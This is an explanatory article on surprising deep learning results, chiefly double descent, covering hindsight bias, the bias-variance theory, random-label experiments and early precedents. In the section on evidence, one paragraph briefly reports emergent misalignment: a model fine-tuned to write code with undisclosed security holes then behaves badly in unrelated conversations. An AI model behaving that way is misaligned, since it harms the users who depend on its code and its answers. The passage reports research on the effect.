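# Deep learning findings that contradicted researchers' expectations: double descent, scaling laws, few-shot learning, grokking and emergent abilities

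## How to tell what researchers expected

Deep learning means training neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple connected units, on large numbers of examples. Almost all of today's leading AI systems use it. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers reported five findings that contradicted what theory, textbooks or common practice had led many of them to expect.

Double descent is a pattern in which a network's error rate on new examples falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. Scaling laws are formulas that describe how a language model's performance improves smoothly with its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Few-shot learning, which made OpenAI's GPT-3 famous in 2020, means doing a task from a handful of examples in the model's input, with no further training. Grokking happens when a network starts getting new examples right long after it has got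 every training example right. Emergent abilities, as researchers first described them, are skills that small models lack and larger ones have, with no trend among the small ones from which to predict them.

Later claims about what researchers expected are weak evidence unless a document from before the result supports them. It is easy to find people who now say that nobody expected these results, and others who say the results were obvious.

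### The basic terms

Suppose a programmer wants a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. She collects and labels 1,000 reviews, trains the network on 800 of them and sets the other 200 aside. The training error is the share of the 800 that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share of the 200 that it gets wrong. She cares about the test error because she already has the answers to the 800.

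Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it classifies a review. An algorithm repeatedly changes them slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, a measure of how bad the network's answers are. Loss is finer-grained than error. The network outputs a probability, and a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. If a review is positive, an output of "60% positive" gives a loss of 0.51 and an output of "90% positive" gives a loss of 0.11. Both count as correct, so going from the first to the second lowers the loss by about four fifths but doesn't change the error. Compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

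A network with enough parameters can get all 800 reviews right by relying on coincidences. If the only review that mentions Tuesday happens to be negative, the network may treat "Tuesday" as a bad sign. Overfitting is when training error falls this way but test error gets worse. *Generalization*, a chapter of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorizes every past paper and scores 100% if the old questions are repeated, but may freeze if they aren't. The other learns patterns and scores 90% in both cases.

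Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The acting was", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicted the one that came next. The training text can be enormous because nobody has to label it. Their examples include Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

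Developers call this first stage pretraining. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for one purpose. The programmer could fine-tune a pretrained language model on her 800 labelled reviews. Or she could leave its parameters unchanged, type in a prompt made up of three labelled reviews followed by an unlabelled one, and let the model continue the text.

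If she publishes her 200 held-back reviews with a scoring rule, so that other groups can compare their models on them, she has made a benchmark. Most claims that a model did better or worse than expected are claims about benchmark scores. These scores can overstate a model's ability because test questions leak into training text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform on such tests and in real use.

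### Hindsight

A researcher who knows that GPT-3 worked cannot easily think like one who didn't know yet. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three of the classic 1975 experiments.

Fischhoff had students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read something false. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been. Across six runs, students rated all 24 reported outcomes as more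 probable if they had read that those outcomes happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who had not read an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of that fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. The same effect can affect anyone who searches old papers for precursors of a famous result.

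Judging an outcome more likely after being told it happened isn't a mistake in itself, because an outcome can teach people something about how such events go, as Fischhoff grants. But people don't notice that their judgment has changed, or can't undo the change. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and were told to answer as they would have without it, and the shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

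A study that Fischhoff ran with Ruth Beyth comes closest to the situation of a scientist recalling past expectations. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people's recall of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only about other objects in the same domain. If this also applies to researchers, learning about later language models could distort their memory of what they expected from GPT-3.

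The size of the bias remains uncertain. A public atlas of replications records three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, two of which failed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. The larger study found the effect, but both used short stories about strangers, and neither tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Recollection is therefore weak evidence, though not worthless. It probably makes the past look less surprising than it was, but people also have a reason to exaggerate the surprise, since a discovery sounds better if nobody saw it coming.

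In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff worries that people who underestimate how much they had to learn in the past become overconfident, and could end up with "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

### Evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is a dated forecast, recorded before the result and specific enough to score. It should give the size of the expected change as well as its direction, because people can be right that bigger models will do better and badly wrong about how much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in forecasts made by language models. They collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs, gave five models the current program, its score and the proposed change, and asked for the new score. Then they compared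 the answers with what training had produced. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes it was scored on, but its predictions captured only about half of the variation in outcomes, and all five models underestimated the size of large changes.

Human experts have made such forecasts too. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 specialists in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) judged 45 pairs of research ideas, with five experts assigned to each prediction. Such exercises are recent, and a forecast shows only what the forecaster expected. Forecasts also exist only for questions that somebody thought to ask.

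The next kind of evidence is a statement made publicly before the result, in a paper, a talk or a blog post. Such statements show who held a view and when, but they are usually too vague to score. For example, a writer who doubts that larger models will "really" understand language has not said which test would settle the question. The people who publish opinions on a controversy are also not a random sample of their field.

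An implied prediction is weaker evidence still, because nobody wrote it down as a forecast, though a theory, a textbook rule or a habit presupposed it. Course notes from Oregon State University for fall 2023 teach that as models get larger, test error first decreases and after a certain point starts to increase. A student who applied this rule would predict failure for a very large network, although the notes contain no forecast about any particular one. Such evidence shows what people's teaching implied, but not whether they believed it about the networks they trained themselves. It is also easy to mistake a missing guarantee for a prediction of failure, since "theory predicted otherwise" can mean either. Dive into Deep Learning, which states the theory carefully, explains that if a model could fit any labels at all, even random ones, then low training error does not guarantee good performance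 on new examples, but does not rule it out either.

Reactions at the time are weaker evidence than all of these, because the people reacting already knew the result. The best of them are peer reviews, since reviewers are experts who have read the paper closely and don't yet know how famous it will become. A review can show disbelief or identify which part of a result seemed strange. But a reviewer who calls a finding unsurprising may be showing hindsight bias, as Fischhoff's students did. Reviewers are also expected to judge novelty, which gives them a reason to call findings unsurprising. Excited posts on social media are biased the other way, toward overstating surprise.

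Later recollections, in interviews, memoirs and anniversary talks, come last. They are mainly useful for finding the documents, though they also show how researchers tell the history of their field.

There are several of these kinds of evidence for one recent finding, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing code with undisclosed security holes, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, as far as its writers know, nobody had predicted this. They wrote that after the fact and had an interest in its being true. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalled that the team had run "a little survey" in which people tried to predict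 the result without being told what it was, and did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a preregistered survey (one whose design was put on record in advance) in which experts failed to predict the result. The preregistered survey makes the other two statements believable, because without it the only evidence would be the team's own word that its discovery was a surprise.

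### Who is "researchers"?

A claim that "researchers expected X" nearly always simplifies a more mixed set of opinions. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed active NLP researchers in May and June of that year and also asked them to guess how their colleagues would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could.

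The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and they lean towards American academics who use Twitter. The percentages are therefore rough, but the sample would have to be very skewed to explain a gap of thirty points. Someone who wrote in 2022 that the field believed in scale could have sincerely reported a consensus that did not exist. A writer's account of their own views is therefore better evidence than their account of what everyone thinks, even when both were written at the same time.

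Even the unpopular position had the support of about one in six respondents. A history that gives only the majority view leaves out the people most worth finding when the majority turns out to be wrong. An account of each finding should therefore name researchers on both sides and allow for those who had never considered the question, who may well have been the largest group.

### Signs that a field has absorbed a finding

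How widely a field has taken up a finding is a separate question from how much the finding surprised people. Four signs help track this uptake, and they may appear at different times.

The plainest evidence for a finding is replication, when another group gets the same result with its own code and models. This is cheap for a small network but not for the largest language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A lack of replication may therefore reflect the cost rather than any doubt about the result.

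It is harder to tell whether an explanation has been accepted. Theorists can prove that an effect must occur in a simplified network and still disagree about why it occurs in real ones. There is stronger evidence of acceptance when researchers who held rival explanations have come to use the same one, and when they can also use it to predict where the effect will be absent.

Changes in practice show in how large researchers make a model, when they stop training it, and whether they collect labelled examples at all. These choices commit money and computing time, so they are better evidence of what researchers think than most of what they write. Practice can also change when nobody can explain the finding that prompted it.

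New findings tend to enter courses and textbooks late and unevenly. Jurafsky and Martin added a new first chapter to their textbook in August 2026, and its opening section presents scaling laws to beginners before any technical material. Three years earlier, students at Oregon State University were still learning, as a general rule, that test error starts to rise once a model gets too large.

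## Double descent: what textbooks predicted and what experiments found

For decades, statistics courses taught that a model can be too small or too large for its data, and that the best size lies in between. The argument starts from the fact that a trained model depends on which examples happened to be in its training set.

Suppose a hundred programmers each collect their own 800 film reviews and train the same kind of network to predict a review's star rating. Then they all try their networks on one new review whose right answer is 4 stars. If the hundred predictions average 3.5, the method has a bias of half a star. The predictions also scatter around 3.5, and the average squared distance from 3.5 is the variance. Write f for the prediction from one training set, t for the right answer and E for an average over training sets. Then

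E[(f − t)²] = (E[f] − t)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The left side is the expected squared error, and the right side is the squared bias plus the variance. If the variance here is 0.25, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Real ratings also vary in ways that nobody could predict from the text, which adds a noise term that no choice of model can reduce.

This formula is an identity, so it holds for every method and doesn't predict how bias or variance changes with network size. A small network can represent few patterns, so its bias is high. A large one can fit many patterns, including accidents of its particular training set, so its variance is high. The textbook prediction, known as the bias-variance trade-off, assumes that bias keeps falling and variance keeps rising as the network grows, so that test error falls and then rises in a U shape, with the best model at the bottom.

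### The prediction in print

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied this reasoning to neural networks in detail and asked how big a network should be. They wrote that a network with enough hidden units (the units between input and output) will pass through every training point, but then risks high variance.

They also trained networks to tell points above a wavy line from points below it, using 100 examples. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best when the line separated the classes cleanly, but a network with one hidden unit did best when the boundary was blurred. In another experiment, they took 1,200 handwritten digits, flipped a fifth of the pixels in each image to make the task harder, and trained networks on 200 images at a time. As they expected, bias fell and variance rose with the number of hidden units, except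 that variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to training that had not converged, and perhaps to their stopping it early.

They concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems" in machine perception and learning, and argued that progress would depend on building the right assumptions into a network by hand. They had thought hard about the matter and stated their view publicly, but they made no numerical prediction that anyone could check.

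The best-known short version of the rule comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the 2001 textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote its warning that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions. Still, a student who took the sentence seriously would not have trained a network until it got every example right. By 2015 the trade-off was so basic that Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, course notes for a class in statistical machine learning, filed it under the heading "You (should) already know this stuff". (This Tibshirani is Ryan, not Robert.)

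Practitioners had a different rule. Belkin and colleagues cite a 2017 tutorial by Ruslan Salakhutdinov for the advice that a network should be large enough to reach zero training loss easily. So before anyone published the double descent curve, practitioners were already aiming for the perfect fit to training data that others considered a warning sign.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the conflict hard to ignore with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one, so a cat might be labeled a truck. With no relationship between images and labels left to learn, they expected training to stall or at least slow down a lot.

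Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only modestly longer training. The table gives their results without explicit regularization. Regularization techniques, such as penalizing large weights, keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

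| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, all four networks scored about 10% on new images, the same as guessing. With the true labels, their test accuracy ranged from about 50% to 86%, even though all four could memorize random labels. A smaller capacity for memorizing therefore doesn't explain why Inception did better than an MLP.

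The result held up at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The group also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

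Networks' ability to fit random labels made the existing theory uninformative. Learning theorists had proved bounds of roughly the form "test error is at most training error plus a penalty for the flexibility of the model". One measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. For a two-class problem, it measures how well the best model in a class can match training labels assigned by coin flip, averaged over many rounds of flips. The score is 0 if the models can do no better than chance and 1 if they can always match perfectly. A network that can fit any random labels scores 1, so the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points between training and test error, which is already the largest gap possible. VC dimension, an older measure based on how many examples a class of models can label in every possible way, fails for the same reason.

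The experiment rules out a wider family of explanations. Any guarantee about test error that depends on the network, the images and the training algorithm, but not on the labels, must also hold for the random labels. The networks trained on those had zero training error and 90% test error, so such a guarantee can't put test error below 90% for the true labels either, even though the actual error may be lower.

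Explicit regularization helped the networks generalize but was not the main reason they did. Turning it all off lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about three points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell much further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Jason Hartford's slides on the paper, also titled *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, report that reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave it scores of 10, 9 and 10, and that it won a best paper award in 2017.

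### The second descent

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks far beyond the supposed danger point could still work, but not what happens as models grow to that size. Belkin and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2018, filled in the curve by training models of many sizes on the same data.

Their cleanest case used random Fourier features, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training sets only the N weights of the second layer. They trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As N grew, test error first followed the textbook U, then climbed to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model could just fit all 10,000 examples but could not classify new ones. Beyond that point test error fell again, ending below the bottom of the U. They called the model size at the peak the interpolation threshold, because a model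 that passes exactly through its training points interpolates them.

They found the same shape on four other datasets, covering photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts. It also appeared in ordinary two-layer networks in which all the weights are trained. With ten classes, such a network has to fit ten output numbers for each example, so the threshold should come at about ten parameters per example. For 4,000 MNIST images that means 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared there.

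The counting rule is rough. By the same arithmetic, Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet might take a billion parameters, and concluded that the classical U-shaped curve better described many ImageNet networks. Yet the Inception network that nearly memorized ImageNet's random labels had only a few tens of millions of parameters. Some of the difference may be because getting labels right is easier than matching every output number exactly.

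Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Small networks are hard to train reliably, so below the threshold the group started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, while above it they started from random weights. Without this reuse of weights, the curve was noisier but the peak was still visible. For random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, the horizontal axis shows the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees after it, so it is reasonable to ask whether this is one curve or two placed side by side. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises a related doubt, that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models.

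Belkin and colleagues also proposed a reason for the second descent. Past the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to pick one with small weights, which gives a smooth function. A larger model has more such settings, so training can find a smoother function. They illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the curve jerked up and down between the points and the overall size of the weights was about 695. With 4,000, the curve was visibly smoother and the size was about 159.

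Small weights can't fully explain low test error. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method that chooses the smallest weights, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first processed the images with a standard filter, the error halved, even though the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

### A worked example with 100 data points

The peak appears in linear regression, where the averages have exact formulas. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) analysed regression past the threshold in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* and recovered double descent there. Hastie was the textbook's first author, and one of the colleagues was Ryan Tibshirani, of the 2015 course notes.

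Suppose an analyst has n = 100 examples and can measure up to 1,000 features of each. The features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. She wants to predict a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ² = 1. The squares of the true weights add up to r² = 5, so always guessing the average would give an expected squared error of 5, on top of the noise. Only the first ten features matter, but she doesn't know that. She uses the first p features and picks the weights that best fit her 100 examples. When p is above 100, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and she picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a linear model reaches this solution if it starts from zero and fits the data exactly.

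Provided that p is at least ten, so that no relevant feature is missing, her expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

σ² · p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and

r² · (1 − n/p) + σ² · n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

The formula has only a variance term below the threshold. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The average is infinite when the number of features is within one of the threshold.

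| Features used (p) | Squared bias | Variance | Total, if only the first 10 features matter | Total, if all 1,000 matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5.62 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 10.62 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 60.05 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.11 | 11.57 | 65.06 |
| 200 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 3.51 | 9.55 |
| 1,000 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The bias and variance columns are for the case where only ten features matter. In that case, error falls from 5 with no features to 0.11 with ten, rises above 11 near the threshold, and then falls again.

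Variance peaks at the threshold because the data barely determine the weights there. Suppose, for example, that two examples have the features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and that the true weights are 1 and 1. The correct values to predict are then 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second value to 2.2, the only weights that fit both examples exactly are 0 and 2. An error of 0.1 in the data has moved each weight by 1, because the two examples are so alike that only a large change in the weights can account for the extra difference between their values.

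If the model has a third, irrelevant feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, many sets of weights fit. The minimum-norm set is about 0.995, 1.005 and 0.1. The extra feature has absorbed the noise, and the two weights that matter are nearly right. Having fewer features than examples also helps, because the model can't fit the noise exactly and averages over it instead. When p is close to n, the model has to fit all the noise, with almost no freedom in which weights it uses to do so.

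The example doesn't settle whether the second descent goes below the first. When only ten features matter, it stays far above. The lowest error past the threshold is about 3.5, near p = 183, compared with 0.11 for the ten-feature model. After that, the error rises again because of bias. A hundred examples can determine the weights along only 100 directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the components in all other directions to zero, so it misses more of the signal as features are added.

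The last column keeps the data and the method the same but spreads the signal evenly over all 1,000 features. The effect of any feature a model leaves out now acts as extra noise, so small models do terribly. The largest model gets 4.61, which beats every model below the threshold and is slightly better than the 5 from guessing the average. The ranking has reversed. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, credit Hastie and colleagues with showing that the minimum can lie past the threshold when the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true pattern. Whether bigger is better therefore depends on how the useful information is distributed in the data, and regression theory alone can't determine that for photographs or English text.

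### Size, training time and data

Most of Belkin's models were small or old-fashioned. Nakkiran and colleagues at Harvard and OpenAI looked for the peak in networks that practitioners used: convolutional networks and ResNets for images, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, for translation.

They also changed the definition of the threshold, because a parameter count doesn't reflect how long a network trains or how hard the data are to fit. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Test error should peak when this number is close to n, the number of examples available. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or n itself can therefore lead to the peak.

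To test the effect of size, they trained ResNet18, a widely used image network, at many different widths. They trained each network for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, meaning that 15% of the training images had a random wrong label. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose and fell again. The standard ResNet18 was the widest in the plot and well past the peak, so anyone who used it off the shelf would have had no reason to suspect that the peak existed.

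The second form of double descent, over training time, was new as far as the researchers knew. A network too small to fit the data keeps improving as training goes on. In a medium-sized network that can barely fit the data, test error falls and then rises, so it is best to stop early. In a large network, test error falls, rises as training error approaches zero, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. People commonly stopped training once test error began to rise, and anyone who did so would have missed the later improvement. Delayed improvement later appeared in a more extreme form in grokking.

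Their third finding was the most surprising, because statisticians and practitioners had at least agreed that more data never hurts. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English on either 4,000 or 18,000 examples. At some network sizes, the larger training set led to a worse test loss. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found a range of sizes at which four times as much data brought no improvement.

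The regression example shows why. With 110 features, only the first ten of them relevant, the expected error is 3.6 with 50 examples, 11.6 with 100 and 1.2 with 200. The error is higher at 100 examples than at 50 because the extra data move the threshold close to the model's size. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is devoted to this case. More data lowers the error curve as a whole but also shifts its peak toward larger models, so the error of a model larger than the threshold rises as the peak approaches its size and falls after the peak has passed.

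### How much depends on label noise

Wrong labels make all of these effects stronger. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the group added label noise. A peak also appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, and in the translation experiments. Double descent over training time, by contrast, never appeared without added noise in the settings where the group looked for it, according to the summary of its experiments.

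Nakkiran and colleagues argued that misspecification is the real cause of the peak, and that noise matters because it makes the data harder for the model to represent. The regression formulas support this. If there is no noise and the model has every relevant feature, the variance is zero and the peak vanishes. But if the signal is spread over 1,000 features, a model with 90 of them has an expected error of about 50 even without noise, because the missing features act as noise.

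From these results, they hypothesized that any change that raises effective complexity lowers test error when a model is well below or well above the threshold, and can increase test error only near it. They acknowledge that "well below" and "well above" have no precise definition, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. There is still some later evidence against it. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that when label noise is high enough relative to the size of the training set, test loss rises again in very wide networks, so an intermediate width is best. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 paper for a general audience, was right to reject both the statisticians' slogan "too large is worse" and the practitioners' slogan "bigger is better".

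### Why most practitioners never saw the peak

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak often disappears if training stops at the best moment. That fits their account, since a network stopped early never reaches zero training error and so never reaches the threshold. They found one exception in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where the peak remained even with ideal stopping. They never saw more training data increase test error when stopping was ideal.

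The peak is well known, but it matters less in practice because early stopping and other regularization are routine. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies that measure how language models improve with size. The peak also does not require a deep network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots the same shape for a ResNet18 and a linear model.

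Early stopping may also explain the odd dip that Geman and colleagues reported in 1992. They had 200 training images and ten classes, so Belkin's counting rule puts their threshold at about 2,000 parameters, which a network with eight hidden units already exceeds. Their largest network, with 24 hidden units and about 6,400 parameters, was well past the threshold. But for each size they stopped training when total error was lowest, which is the procedure most likely to hide a peak.

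## Double descent: forgotten precedents, explanations and reception

Physicists had published a double descent curve before Geman and colleagues wrote about the bias-variance trade-off in 1992. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had printed Belkin's paper, traced the curve back to 1989.

### Thirty years of peaks

The early papers studied minimum-norm linear regression, the method in the worked example with 100 data points, under names such as "pseudo-inverse solution". In 1989 Vallet and two co-authors used it to train classifiers on artificial data and plotted test error against the number of training examples. The error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. Opper and three colleagues proved in 1990 that, in certain settings with very many features, the error drops as soon as the ratio of examples to features, n/N, moves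 away from 1. Adding features lowers this ratio, as removing examples does, so their curve, read from right to left, already shows what happens as a model grows past the interpolation threshold.

Pattern-recognition researchers came even closer. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin took a classifier with as many features as examples and improved it by adding features that were pure noise. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data. Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare his graphs with Belkin's, but acknowledge that Belkin's results go well beyond the older ones, which didn't cover neural networks or random forests. The journal published a response in 2020, *Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon*.

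We can only infer why so few machine-learning researchers knew this work. Specialists called the effect "peaking", which probably didn't help. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review by Viering and Loog, warns that the same word also describes a different curve. Vallet's group had also shown in 1989 that regularization helps suppress the peak, so a reader could take it for a defect of one crude method and see no reason to explore what lay beyond it. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues gave similar reasons for what they called the "historical absence" of the curve, noting that statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or else regularized.

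Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar found a further reason in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). Statisticians traditionally measured a model's error at the inputs it was trained on, with fresh noise in the values to predict. A model that fits its data exactly repeats the old noisy value at each of those inputs, however many parameters it has, so a statistician who used this measure could never have seen a second descent. In the regression example, the model's expected error by this measure would be 1, the variance of the noise, with either 100 or 1,000 features.

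Specialists now cite the precedents. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020), posted two months after the letter, acknowledges that a similar effect had been known in least-squares regression for decades. Not everyone knows of the precedents, though. In *Double Descent*, a column for mathematicians, Trefethen (2026) fitted polynomials to 51 points on a steep curve. The largest error passed ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial runs exactly through every point, and fell again at higher degrees. Trefethen dates the first half of this graph to 1901 and the second to the 1970s, and asks whether anybody had combined them before 2019. Duin had already done so for linear classifiers.

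### Doubts about overfitting in the 1990s

Neural-network researchers also came to doubt the U-curve, in their case because they trained large networks and didn't see the expected overfitting. In 1991, Martin and Pittman, who were training networks to read hand-printed characters, reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped. Theirs was the earliest such report known to Caruana, Lawrence and Giles when they wrote *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000).

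In a 1995 note, the prominent statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized neural networks don't overfit. Belkin (2021) quotes the question in *Fit without fear* as a sign that the standard theory was already in trouble. Practice had departed from the rule more than twenty years before Belkin's curve, though Breiman was asking about something people had observed, not making a forecast. Bayesian statisticians were less puzzled. They give each possible function a prior probability, and the number of parameters matters much less if complicated functions get little prior probability. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson quotes David MacKay's 1995 remark that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points.

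Peter Bartlett argued in 1997 that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. As Caruana and colleagues summarize the result, the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting grows no faster than A^(2l), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is a limit on the total size of the weights and l is the number of layers. In a two-layer network, doubling A multiplies this bound by 16, while doubling the number of units without changing A leaves it about the same. Bartlett therefore had a reason to expect good results from a large network if its weights stayed small. In the same year, Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi reported that networks larger than a task seemed to require could have lower test error, and they recommended worrying less about excess parameters.

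Caruana and colleagues tested this fear. They trained networks of 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car, with only 100 to 1,000 training examples per problem. The largest network had about 100,000 parameters. On four problems, the oversized networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the other three, they did so slightly worse that the group needed many runs to confirm the difference. The group concluded that it is better to make a network too large than too small.

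They also looked at why, and found that as the 800-unit network trained, its predictions came to resemble those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network. Stopping a large network's training early enough therefore produces something like a small network. Training with conjugate gradient, a faster method, led to larger weights and more overfitting.

These researchers expected extra size to do little harm, or some good. None of them predicted a peak in test error, and Caruana's group had little chance of finding one because early stopping tends to hide it. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro came closest to the modern picture when they widened two-layer networks and found that test error kept falling after training error had reached zero. Like Bartlett, they suspected that the size of the weights was the real limit on what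 a network could fit.

### Theory, forums and classrooms

Theorists soon followed up on Belkin's paper. Hastie and colleagues posted their analysis of regression in March 2019, three months after it appeared. In June, Bartlett and three co-authors posted *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, a study of when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. They called this one of the "key mysteries" that deep learning had uncovered.

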